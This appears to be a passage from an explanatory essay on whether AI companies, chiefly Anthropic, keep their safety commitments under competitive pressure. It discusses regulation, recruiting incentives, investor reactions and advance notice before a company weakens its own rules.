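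Williams and Freund suggest several promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. They also argue that a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

### Competitive pressure

A company that fears falling behind can pause more easily if its competitors slow down too. The July 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" was an attempt to remove that fear. Employees can pressure their managers, but a letter can't bind a company or prove to it that its rivals are slowing down.

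Laws could do both. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called in November for mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, and for stronger risk assessments that also cover models companies use internally. These rules would apply to careful and careless developers alike, at least within one country.

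Amodei also uses competition for staff to encourage other companies to adopt responsible practices. thezvi quotes him as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in it. This could spread measures that are cheap and visible to job applicants, but probably not a long pause. thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead competitors about its importance.

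Investors may be more tolerant of caution than companies fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its training delay in November. But the company had been public for less than two weeks, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. One rise in such an unsettled period is weak evidence of how investors would treat a six-month pause.

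It is still unclear from the record whether companies will act. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards on doubt alone, but they were ready and affordable. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were costly, but they followed serious incidents that had attracted intense scrutiny. Anthropic chose its November delay although no trigger had fired. thezvi finds that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts its own interests and sometimes does not.

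A better test would be a case in which a trigger fires, the required response is expensive and competitors do not follow. Researchers would have to count the rules that companies weakened beforehand as well as those they broke, because a company could otherwise keep a perfect record by rewriting every rule it was about to break. They would also have to compare the date of each change with the test results the company had at the time.

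Companies could make such rewrites harder by requiring advance notice. Changes to Anthropic's policy need the approval of its board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If it had to give six months' notice before weakening a rule, it could not easily change the rule for a model it had almost finished. Following a burdensome rule for those six months while competitors moved ahead would also be much stronger evidence of commitment than a new promise.
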